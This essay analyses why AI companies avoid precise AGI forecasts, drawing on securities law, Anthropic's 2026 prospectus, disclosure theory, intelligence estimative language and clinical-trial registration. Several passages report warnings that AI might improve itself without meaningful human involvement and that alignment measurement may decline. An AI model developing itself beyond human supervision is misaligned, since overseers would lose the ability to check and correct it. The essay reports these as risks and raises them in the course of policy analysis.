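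A stronger reply, at least for timelines, is that mistakes are easier to see when a forecast includes a number. Extinction forecasts are nearly impossible to check in time to be useful, but a forecast about AI and mathematics could be checked within two years. The researchers' estimate of 2054 was about as unreliable as Narayanan and Kapoor would have expected. Because the researchers gave a year, everyone can now see that the estimate was wrong, by how much and in which direction. Narayanan and Kapoor also forecast that businesses and governments will take decades to reorganize around AI, but they give no year by which a lack of reorganization would support their forecast or a great deal of it would count against it.

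## Securities law and the cost of a precise forecast

The risk of investor lawsuits gives companies their own reason to avoid numbers. If a chief executive says AGI will arrive in 2028, people may buy shares because of that forecast, and if 2028 passes without AGI, they may say the company misled them. A vaguer forecast is safer under American law, but by less than one might expect, because in 1995 Congress set out to protect company forecasts, including exact ones.

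### The safe harbour

Investors who sue over a forecast usually rely on Rule 10b-5, an anti-fraud rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They have to show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement that mattered to investors. In the early 1990s companies complained that any sharp fall in their share price brought a lawsuit, which made forecasts too risky to publish. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gave them a safe harbour, a set of conditions under which they can't be held liable for a forecast.

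The Act defines forward-looking statements to include projections of revenue and other financial items, management's plans and objectives (including those for products), statements about future economic performance, and the assumptions behind any of these. "We aim to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028" is plainly an objective. "Somebody will build AGI by 2028" fits less well because it is about the whole industry, though a company could argue that it is an assumption behind its plans.

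A company can then defeat a private lawsuit by showing that it identified the statement as forward-looking and attached "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make the result differ from the forecast. It also wins if the statement was too minor to matter to investors, or if the investors can't prove that the speaker actually knew it was false or misleading.

The Act joins these conditions with "or", and several appeals courts have concluded that adequate warnings protect even a forecast that the speaker didn't believe. On that reading, a company that privately expected AGI in 2035 could announce 2028, list the specific obstacles, and avoid liability to shareholders for the forecast. The Act also creates no duty to update a forecast, but a forecast log depends on updates.

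The safe harbour doesn't stop the SEC from bringing its own case, covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, and excludes any statement "made in connection with an initial public offering".

Courts generally dismiss claims based on vague optimism, which they call puffery, on the grounds that no reasonable investor would rely on a remark like "AI will transform every industry". Vague speakers therefore don't need a safe harbour, while precise ones have to write careful warnings and may have to defend them in court.

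### Two suits against Tesla

In February 2023, investors sued Tesla and its head, Elon Musk, in *Lamontagne v. Tesla* over four years of statements about self-driving software. Throughout that period, Musk had given dates for when the software would be ready. In February 2019, for example, he said that full self-driving would be "feature complete" that year and added, "That is not a question mark." When the investors sued, the cars still needed an attentive driver.

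A federal judge in California dismissed the complaint in September 2024 but allowed the investors to amend it. She held that the safe harbour covered statements about Tesla's plans for the technology. Musk's tone of certainty would have earned him a poor Brier score, but the statute still protected his dates.

An appeals court had explained the reasoning in an earlier suit, *Wochos v. Tesla*. In May 2017 Tesla said it was on track to make 5,000 Model 3s a week at some point that year. It made 260 in the whole third quarter, and didn't reach 5,000 in a week until the end of June 2018. The investors argued that "on track" described the present, and that Musk knew the production line was nowhere near ready. The court rejected this argument in January 2021. The judges reasoned that anyone who announces a goal implies it is achievable, so if investors could sue over that implication, the safe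 harbour would protect almost nothing. The safe harbour didn't cover statements about what Tesla had already done, but the investors hadn't adequately shown that any of those were false.

Tesla won the lawsuit even though it had named an event, a quantity and a deadline, and missed the deadline by about six months. A listed AI company that said it was "on track" for an automated researcher by March 2028 could expect similar treatment if its warnings were good. It would face more legal risk if it said it had already built one.

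There is some evidence that the protection changes what companies publish. The accounting researchers Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson compared high-technology firms before and after the 1995 Act and found that more of them issued forecasts afterwards, with no clear loss of accuracy. The boom of the late 1990s may explain part of the increase, because firms had good news to share.

### Why a first offering is different

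A company loses the safe harbour when it sells shares to the public for the first time. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue over a materially false statement in the registration statement, the document that contains the prospectus, without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. If the price fell 10% below the offer price and a court attributed the fall to a misstatement, buyers could claim up to about $8 billion.

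Some older defences remain. In *Omnicare* (2015) the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, although it can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. Judges also read a forecast together with the warnings around it. An appeals court rejected a suit on that basis in 1993 over bonds for Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino, whose prospectus had expressed a belief that the casino could pay its debts. An SEC rule protects forecasts in filed documents if the company makes them in good faith and with a reasonable basis.

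A company could therefore write in a prospectus "we believe there is a 40% chance of this by 2028", explain its method, and probably survive a legal challenge. But few lawyers would recommend taking that risk when the company can leave the forecast out without penalty.

| Statement | By a listed company | In a first prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| "AI will transform every industry" | puffery | puffery |
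| "We aim to automate AI research by March 2028", with specific warnings | the safe harbour applies | no safe harbour, but the older defences may work |
| "We have automated AI research", if that is false | liable if investors prove knowledge or recklessness | liable even for an honest mistake |

The restrictions begin before the prospectus appears. A company may not offer its shares until it has publicly filed, and the SEC counts publicity that stirs up interest as an offer. A rule for companies going public protects the factual information they regularly give customers, but not their forecasts. When Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing, it said that it hadn't set the number of shares or the price, and that the notice wasn't an offer.

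Three days later the company published *When AI builds itself*, which warned that AI might soon improve itself without meaningful human involvement. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was calling for an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to go public. The rules evidently didn't stop the company from discussing AI's future.

### What Anthropic told investors

The safe harbour didn't apply to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, because it was for an initial public offering. Its risk section runs to 69,800 words, about 30% of the document, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026).

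*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning in the company's prospectus that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In other warnings, Anthropic wrote that its models "increasingly perform our research", including safety research, and that its ability to measure whether they are aligned "may decline". None of these warnings includes a date or a probability, so investors can't tell from them how likely the company thinks these outcomes are, or whether it expects them this decade.

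The same problem affects the business plan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. By his account, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. Shareholders would care a great deal about when Anthropic might achieve it.

The document became more definite in November. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI speeding up AI research, which *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes as a doubling of the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In its first amendment, on 2 November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reported the next day that the company had based this on internal estimates and expectations about future models, and had not found that any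 current model exceeded the threshold. In the second amendment, on 10 November, Anthropic said it had determined that it had met the threshold.

"May imminently" is a poor forecast because it gives no probability or deadline, yet it was resolved in only eight days, probably with help from securities law. Courts have held that a company can mislead investors by warning that something "may" happen when it already has, and in 2021 an appeals court revived part of a suit against Google's parent company on that ground. Once Anthropic had reached its conclusion, keeping the old wording would have been legally dangerous. The SEC's public database also keeps each dated version, so the filings serve as a small forecast log.

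The new statement is harder to check than it looks. Anthropic based the determination on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had seen current models do. In the system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic said that the model itself hadn't met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true. Somebody who bet in October that Anthropic would declare the threshold met by the end of the year has won, but not somebody who bet that a released model would meet it. METR's estimate, published between the two amendments, put the overall pace at Anthropic at 1.9 times the old pace, which is just short of a doubling even before subtracting the part not due to AI.

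### What Anthropic told everyone else

Anthropic's executives have been more precise outside the prospectus. In May 2026, Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). His forecast specifies an event, a probability and a date, so it is better than the company's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027, which had no probability. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Nolan reports that in the prospectus, Anthropic says only that concern about such risks exists even "within our organization".

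Clark's forecast seems to conflict with the prospectus. 杨 reports that in the first amendment Anthropic said it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human supervision and understanding, even if that became technically possible. So Clark thinks AI will more likely than not do something by 2028 that his own company doesn't plan to allow, at least without supervision. He may have meant that AI will be able to do it, or that some other company will let it, and a written test for the forecast would have let investors tell which.

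The contrast is what one would expect if lawyers had taken the numbers out. Chakravorti found a warning in the prospectus that Anthropic's public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", so the company knows that candor carries legal risk. The warning is about as close as the public record comes to written evidence of a motive for vagueness, although it doesn't show that anybody removed a forecast for that reason. Mowshowitz suggests a more ordinary motive, that Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

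Anthropic is now a listed company, so the safe harbour can cover its new forecasts as long as they aren't connected with the offering. If it gave no probabilities in October because of Section 11, that excuse is much weaker for anything it publishes from now on.

### When silence is revealing

The law can give a company reason to keep quiet, but silence can also hurt the company. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed how silence can look so bad that everyone ends up disclosing.

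Suppose ten AI companies each know what share of their research AI does without help, and that the shares are 10%, 20%, and so on up to 100%. An auditor can confirm any figure that a company publishes. Investors like high figures, and they assume that a silent company is average, at 55%. Every company at 60% or above then gains by publishing. That leaves only the companies from 10% to 50% silent, so investors lower their guess to 30%. The companies at 40% and 50% then publish, which brings the average for the rest down to 20%, so the company at 30% publishes too. The company at 20% publishes next for the same reason. Only the company at 10% has nothing to gain by publishing, and investors can infer its figure because every other company has published.

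The argument that companies will disclose information without being forced to holds only if publishing is cheap and investors know that the company has the information. In 1985 the accounting theorist Ronald Dye showed that if some companies might know nothing, those with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for them. A company head who won't name a date for AGI benefits from this, since an honest person might well have no idea.

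The most important condition is that an auditor can check the figure. If anyone could falsely claim 100% without being caught, publishing a figure would prove nothing, and staying silent would no longer look suspicious. An auditor could, at least in principle, verify a company's share of automated research, but not a chief executive's belief that AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030, because nobody else can observe that belief.

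### Cheap talk

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied that situation in a 1982 paper. In their model, talk is "cheap" when the speaker loses nothing by making a statement and nobody can verify it. The speaker knows a figure that the listener doesn't and wants the listener to believe a somewhat different one.

Suppose a company's true estimate of the chance of AGI by 2030 is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, and the company wants investors to believe a figure ten points higher. If investors took its numbers at face value, it would add ten points to each. Investors who understood this would subtract ten, so the company would have to add more, and investors could no longer infer its exact estimate from the exact number it gave.

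A company can still report its estimate honestly in rough categories, even if it would like investors to believe a higher number. Suppose it uses only two words, "unlikely" for estimates below 30% and "likely" for those above. Investors who hear "unlikely" assume 15%, the middle of that range, and those who hear "likely" assume 65%. A company whose estimate is exactly 30% would like them to believe 40%, which is 25 points from either answer, so it has no reason to prefer one word. At any other estimate, the honest word serves the company better. The company therefore has no reason to misuse the words, and investors have no reason to interpret them differently.

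If the speaker's bias is *b*, written as a fraction, the largest number of categories that can survive is the largest whole number *N* for which

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

A bias of ten points (*b* = 0.1) allows two categories, and a bias of one point allows seven. At 25 points or more, only one category is left, so investors learn nothing from what the company says.

This complicates the case for the proposed disclosure standard. In the model, a speaker with that bias can credibly convey no more than two vague words, so being vague isn't deceptive. If a rule forced the company to say "73%", sensible investors would interpret it as "likely". Real listeners are less sophisticated, and many would take the 73% literally, which could leave them worse off than if the company had been vague. But most people dislike lying even when nobody can catch them, so real speakers are also more honest than the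 model assumes.

A company's bias can be smaller when several audiences hear the same forecast. An early date for AGI may attract investors, but it may also persuade legislators to restrict the company. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in 1989 that a public statement can be credible even when a private one to either audience would not be, because the incentives to mislead each audience partly cancel out.

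Statements that hurt the speaker are also easier to believe. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, warned publicly about human extinction. Some people suspected the warning was marketing, but the commentary site The State of AI (not Benaich's annual report) answered that no underwriter wants such headlines in the weeks before a share sale. That suggests Hubinger was sincere, though not that he was right.

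A company's spending can show more about what it expects than its public statements do. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion. No company would sign for that much if it expected AI to stall next year. But the contracts would also make sense if AI sold extremely well without ever becoming AGI, so they are better evidence of how much demand the company expects than of when it expects AGI.

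### Proposals to compel disclosure

Chakravorti, the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, wants Anthropic to file a "Public Risk Statement" alongside its prospectus, describing the harm its products could do to everyone else. He argues that the prospectus covers harms only as potential costs to Anthropic. It mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and doesn't mention the loss of workers' skills at all. In the new statement, Anthropic would have to disclose who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

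Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against those of other people. Delaware law already requires it to produce a periodic statement of how it has served those its conduct materially affects, so the proposal has some basis in existing law. Chakravorti has an interest in the outcome, since his evidence comes from a 103-entry register of AI harms that he created. The entries are cases people can look up, such as a fraud-detection algorithm in the Netherlands that wrongly flagged someone. The proposal is therefore well suited to reporting past harm. It doesn't cover when more powerful AI will arrive, and if the statement carried the same liability as a prospectus, Anthropic's lawyers would presumably hedge it with words like "may" and "could".

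OpenAI's proposal is closer to the subject of timelines. In the September 2026 post that announced its research intern, OpenAI wrote that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress toward recursive self-improvement, and that it would keep publishing in the meantime. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published three days later, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including shared measures of that progress (Lehane, 2026). The rules would apply only to the handful of laboratories building the most capable systems. They would give OpenAI, and everyone else, a good deal of information about its rivals.

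The request's strength is that it covers measurements rather than predictions. An auditor can check how often agents succeed at research tasks, so Grossman and Milgrom's argument could begin to apply, with each published figure making the remaining silence look worse. It hasn't applied so far, partly because the companies measure different things. OpenAI counts the hours that agents run, while Anthropic estimates the share of research that Claude leads, so investors can't rank the companies. Shared measures would fix that, and outsiders could then use the figures to make their own forecasts without having to trust a chief executive's.

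Lehane says that OpenAI supported California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both laws require large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents, but neither requires a forecast. A developer in California has to describe the thresholds it uses to recognize dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't have to estimate when a model will reach them, an estimate that signatories of the EU's code do make. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company can avoid the risk of breaking this rule with a wrong date by not giving one.

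### What a scored log would change

A log can't verify a belief at the moment when somebody states it, but it can make the statement cost something later. Suppose a company gains an amount *g* for each unit by which it exaggerates a probability. Exaggerating by *x* raises its expected Brier score by *x*², and if its reputation suffers *k* times that increase, the company's net gain is

*gx* − *kx*²

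The company's net gain is greatest when its exaggeration, *x*, equals *g*/(2*k*). The company exaggerates whenever it has anything to gain, because the penalty for a small exaggeration is close to zero. But if people care twice as much about the score, the exaggeration halves. Investors who can guess the usual size of the exaggeration can subtract it, so the numbers are informative again even though they are still exaggerated.

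The weak point is that people may not care much about the score. A forecast for 2030 is scored in 2030, when the executive may have already sold shares or moved on. Forecasts about the next year would bring the penalty for a bad one sooner.

Anthropic already keeps something like a log for its safety work. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original text of goals that the company has completed or changed. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal of finding weaknesses in its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for finding them. It gave a target date of 1 January 2027 and stated "moderate confidence". It recorded the goal as completed on 6 October. Anthropic gave no numerical probability and grades itself, but the entry has a test, a deadline and a dated result. Anthropic could add Clark's forecast for 2028 to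 the same page with little extra work.

Such a log probably adds only modest legal risk for a listed company. By publishing a 40% probability beside an ambitious goal, the company warns that it is more likely to miss the goal than meet it, and a court might well find that more meaningful than several pages of standard risks. The danger is that if a company logs 70% while its internal planning documents assume 20%, shareholders could use the documents as evidence that it knew the forecast was misleading. That would deter dishonest entries, but it might also lead a nervous lawyer to advise the company not to log anything.

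A voluntary log has little effect on companies that don't join. They can imply that they have no forecast, which works for the reason Dye gives. A rule could reduce this problem by requiring every large developer either to enter probabilities or to state that it has none, including in its internal plans. A claim to have none would be a statement of present fact, so an auditor could check it and a court could punish the company if it were false.

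## Intelligence estimates and clinical trials as precedents

No AI company has worked under a disclosure standard like this one, but people in two other fields have followed parts of it for years. American intelligence analysts have to express likelihood in defined words, and medical researchers have to record in advance what a clinical trial will measure. Researchers have measured how well these rules work, which nobody can yet do for AGI claims.

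### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951, American intelligence officials told their government that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked one of them, Sherman Kent, what odds they had in mind. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the planner had assumed much lower odds. Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, and their odds ranged from 20% to 80%. They had worked on the text together without noticing their disagreement. No attack came, so the forecast's Brier score would have been anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64, depending on which member's odds were used.

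Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) describe a more serious case in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. In 1961 the heads of the American armed forces privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success. But they wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean good odds.

Kent's remedy was a chart that tied five phrases to ranges of odds. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought this gave language a false precision, and he gave up on getting everyone to adopt it. He also noticed that analysts liked phrases that seemed definite but left nobody responsible for what they meant. Fear of being wrong was apparently enough to make these analysts vague, even without a financial motive.

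*Analytic Standards*, a directive from the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, includes an official chart of seven terms for likelihood (ICD 203; ODNI, 2015). Analysts who express a likelihood in words have to use these terms or a matching set of synonyms.

| Term in ICD 203 | Range | Nearest term on the old chart | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | 1–5% | almost certainly not | 2–12% |
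| very unlikely | 5–20% | none | |
| unlikely | 20–45% | probably not | 20–40% |
| roughly even chance | 45–55% | chances about even | 40–60% |
| likely | 55–80% | probable | 63–87% |
| very likely | 80–95% | none | |
| almost certain | 95–99% | almost certain | 87–99% |

A 90% chance is "almost certain" on the old chart but "very likely" in the directive, so readers need to know which one the writer is using.

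Under the directive, analysts should also state what they expect to happen and when, and whether a judgment has changed since the last report. They should not avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong. A timeline claim that met these requirements would be far better than most.

But the directive doesn't require anyone to check whether forecasts were accurate. Agencies review reports for the quality of their reasoning and expression, and even that is hard to do consistently. In *Better Together*, 15 raters applied the directive's criteria to 64 reports on made-up problems. A single rater's marks were unreliable, and the study recommends using at least three raters. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) notes that most intelligence organizations don't track accuracy, so they don't know how good their forecasts are.

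Analysts can also include the chart without using its terms. A 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the American presidential election included the chart, but Friedman and colleagues point out that its key judgments used none of the terms. Analysts wrote "high confidence" instead, which under the directive describes how good the basis for a judgment is. In an opinion piece for The Cipher Brief, someone who has written and edited thousands of assessments says that only a tiny percentage used the framework, and objects that no one can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. The objection seems unfair, since four of the directive's seven ranges are at least 15 points wide.

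### What readers take the words to mean

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested whether readers understand the directive's words as intended. They showed 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, eight sentences from American intelligence reports. According to one, the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. For each sentence, participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the reports' writers meant.

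The researchers randomly assigned participants to four formats. They measured overlap by dividing the percentage points that a participant's range and the official range shared by the total the two spanned. For someone who took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, when the official range is 5–20%, the overlap was 10 points out of 19, or 53%.

| What participants saw | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
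|---|---|---|
| the words alone | 32% | 59% |
| a link to the chart | 39% | 64% |
| a pop-up with the range | 40% | 65% |
| the range in brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

Only 47% of the people with a link to the chart opened it, and those who did looked at it for about two of the eight sentences. A company that defines "likely" on a separate page should therefore expect most readers to miss the definition.

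The brackets succeeded partly because participants could copy the numbers in front of them. Even so, nearly one in five best estimates fell outside a range printed in the same sentence. The experiment also doesn't show whether people would make better decisions with the numbers.

Negative words were harder to interpret. Best estimates for "unlikely" had a standard deviation of about 21 points, compared with 13 for "likely". A sceptic who says AGI is unlikely by 2030 may therefore leave an audience more confused than an optimist who says it is likely. The sceptic has at least as much reason to add a numerical probability.

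### How much precision is worth

A critic could answer that the numbers are mostly noise and that vague words fairly reflect what forecasters know. Friedman and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by the US government. The forecasts covered 380 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

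The volunteers gave their forecasts as percentages. The researchers rounded each one to the middle of a broader range, as if the forecaster had used a word instead of a number, and recalculated the Brier scores. If the extra precision had been noise, rounding would not have worsened the scores. The table shows how much worse they became on average. The superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year.

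| Forecasts rounded into | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| ICD 203's seven ranges | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| three equal ranges | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| two equal ranges | 31.4% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' losses look very large because their original errors were small. Suppose one of them gives an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen. The score is 0.0004. With only two ranges, the forecast becomes 25% and the score becomes 0.0625, which is about 156 times as bad. A few questions like this can dominate an average. The superforecasters' median loss with two ranges was 142%.

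Friedman and colleagues emphasize that using even the official ranges consistently reduced accuracy, but the loss was under 1% for forecasters as a whole. A company head who said "likely, by which I mean 55–80%, by the end of 2030" would therefore lose very little accuracy by not choosing an exact percentage. The substantial loss comes from using only two terms, such as "we expect" and "we don't expect". In the cheap-talk model, two terms were also the most that a speaker with a ten-point bias could use.

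However, the calculation assumes that everyone who hears a word knows the middle of its official range. Most of Wintle's participants did not, at least when they saw only the words. Misunderstanding probably causes more error than rounding, so putting a defined range beside the word may provide most of the benefit of a precise number.

The main limit in applying these results to AGI is that the forecasts all covered short periods. On average, the volunteers made them 76 days before the question closed. The results held across the time horizons in the data, but nobody knows whether a forecaster looking ten years ahead can usefully tell 60% from 70%.

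### Fifteen Canadian analysts

Professional analysts have used numbers too. The US Defense Intelligence Agency tried percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976, according to a history published by the CIA. In a longer trial, Canadian government analysts covering the Middle East and Africa gave their forecasts a number from 0 to 10. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 of these forecasts, made by 15 analysts between March 2005 and December 2011. Two experts from outside the analysts' division judged what had happened.

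The analysts did very well. Their forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their average Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for always forecasting the overall frequency of events. Their main fault was underconfidence, especially on the harder and more important questions. Mandel and Barnes found that making the forecasts more extreme afterwards, for example by treating 7.5 out of 10 as 9, cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Nobody could have discovered or corrected this bias without numerical probabilities.

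The study doesn't show that writing down numbers made the analysts accurate, because it had no similar group of analysts who worked without numbers. It also doesn't show what happens when forecasters publish numbers, because the unit left them out of its finished reports and the officials who received those reports saw only words. Barnes had promoted the numbers within the unit himself, and by his account the staff resisted at first and then got used to them.

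Mandel and Barnes couldn't cleanly score about a third of the 2,315 forecasts that didn't depend on some other event, even though the analysts were trained and their managers checked their wording. About 16% had no number because the analyst had written something like "could" or "might". Of those with numbers, about 20% described the event too loosely for a clear verdict or had a similar problem. That left 1,562, or 67%, with both a number and a clear outcome, and a few more dropped out for technical reasons. Adding plausible scores for the missing cases didn't change the results much, and the average score stayed below 0.1.

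The analysts did not assign numbers to conditional forecasts ("if X happens, Y is likely"), which made up another 15% of their judgments. The study therefore does not show how well people make such forecasts, which include the AI Futures Project's dates for a world without a substantial slowdown.

Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, suspected that many of the questions were easy. More than half of the forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, which requires being nearly certain and right, and experts rated the questions' difficulty only after the fact. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, looked at 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 could be scored, and found no support for the idea that easy topics explained the good results. But a question that is hard for an analyst, such as whether a government will survive the next six months, may still be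 far easier than when AGI will arrive.

### Registering a trial

Clinical trials are a better test of the forecast log. A trial of a heart drug may measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and a good deal else. The primary outcome is the measure that the researchers say will decide whether the treatment worked. If they can choose it after seeing the results, even a useless drug will often appear to do something. With ten independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

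1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

A speaker who predicts "AGI" and picks the definition later has the same advantage.

A 1997 American law led to ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register where researchers enter a trial's purpose, design and outcomes. The register keeps dated versions of each entry, so readers can see later changes. Many major medical journals began to refuse to publish trials that hadn't been registered in advance, which gave researchers a strong reason to register.

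*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same American government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. None of the earlier trials had been registered before publication, while all the later ones had.

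Registration may have stopped researchers from choosing flattering outcomes. The best evidence is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to present those measures as primary, the success rate might have stayed about the same.

But Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the fall. Because every trial after 2000 was registered and none before it was, anything else that changed at about that time could also explain the fall. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add. The institute had also become much more involved in running the trials. They could largely rule out tougher comparisons as an explanation, since about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods.

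Their list of trials suggests that part of the drop may have come from a change in how success was measured. Roughly half of the earlier trials used measures such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, but only 4 of the later 25 did. Such measures are usually easier to improve than survival. This can't explain the whole drop, because even among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, the share showing a benefit fell from about 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

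The timing of registration is another problem. Twelve of the 25 later trials were funded before the 1997 law, so their investigators almost certainly did not register outcomes before the trials began. They registered them before publication, which is a weaker safeguard, comparable to registering an AGI forecast for 2030 in 2028.

Large trials often find no benefit anyway. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reviewed 120 very large trials in many areas of medicine and found that 33 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Registration probably explains part of the fall from 57% to 8% in the heart trials, but the fall is too large to attribute to registration alone.

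### When nobody reads the register

A log helps only if someone compares it with what people later say. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) did this for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. It checked each of the 67 reports against the outcomes that the researchers had specified in the trial's protocol or register entry before the trial began. Researchers may change an outcome, often for good reasons, as long as they say so, so *COMPare* counted only undeclared changes.

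It found problems in 58 of the 67 trials (87%). The reports correctly presented 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes not labeled as new, an average of more than five per trial. All five journals had publicly endorsed the reporting guidelines that forbid this.

The 87% may slightly overstate the problem, because a single undeclared minor outcome was enough for a trial to be counted. Goldacre and colleagues deliberately didn't judge whether a change was harmful. But an earlier review that they cite found that switching outcomes had favoured significant results in half the trials where researchers could check.

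The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. *The Lancet* published 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days. One journal told the team that it used its own judgment about which outcomes to report. These journals had the power to enforce the rule and had promised to do so, but they failed to and were mostly unwilling to acknowledge it.

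Checking each trial was also slow, taking between one and seven hours, with a second person verifying the work and a senior colleague repeating it. The team published all its coding sheets so that anyone could challenge them, and acknowledged two errors among 756 discrepancies. It also disclosed that it had added two unplanned measures to its own study. A keeper of an AI forecast log would benefit from copying these practices, and would need funding for the staff time. The work might be even harder because a chief executive may revise a forecast informally, such as on a podcast, whereas a trial ends with a formal report.

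### Where AGI differs

Intelligence analysts have managers who review their forecasts, and trial researchers need journals to publish their results and regulators to approve their drugs, but a company head can post a date for AGI without anyone's permission. Tetlock and Mellers think that having to answer for their judgments helped the Canadian analysts. In Tetlock's earlier research, political experts did worst on long-range forecasts, often for five years or more, and when they had strong theories and didn't feel accountable, a description that fits many people who forecast AGI.

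The analysts also made many forecasts and found out quickly whether they were right, since 96% of the forecasts covered less than a year. Suppose that events a forecaster calls 75% likely happen 90% of the time. After 100 such forecasts, about 90 will have come true. A well-calibrated forecaster would get 90 or more right less than once in 1,000 tries. A single forecast that comes true favours underconfidence over good calibration by only 90 to 75. AGI can arrive at most once, so a bias can't be detected from a log of AGI dates alone, the way it was from the Canadian scores.

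Another difference is that the Canadian analysts were forecasting other people's actions, while the head of an AI company is partly forecasting the company's own work. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* reports the nearest medical parallel, in which trial leaders gave probabilities for their own projects. On average they gave a 72% chance of finishing on time, and 13% of trials did. They gave a 79% chance of recruiting enough patients, and 43% of trials managed it. Their Brier score for finishing on time was 0.52, about twice as bad as saying 50% every time. The leaders knew their projects better than anyone and gave probabilities for clearly defined events, but they were still far too optimistic. Because their forecasts were on record, outsiders could at least learn to discount the next ones.

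That kind of correction works when projects finish. Tetlock and Mellers note that forecasters whose event hasn't happened often say it will if everyone waits a bit longer. Clinical trials limit this defence because researchers eventually have to count the patients who died. Someone who predicts AGI can use it for decades. They can also dispute whether AGI has already arrived, whereas doctors rarely disagree about whether a patient has died.
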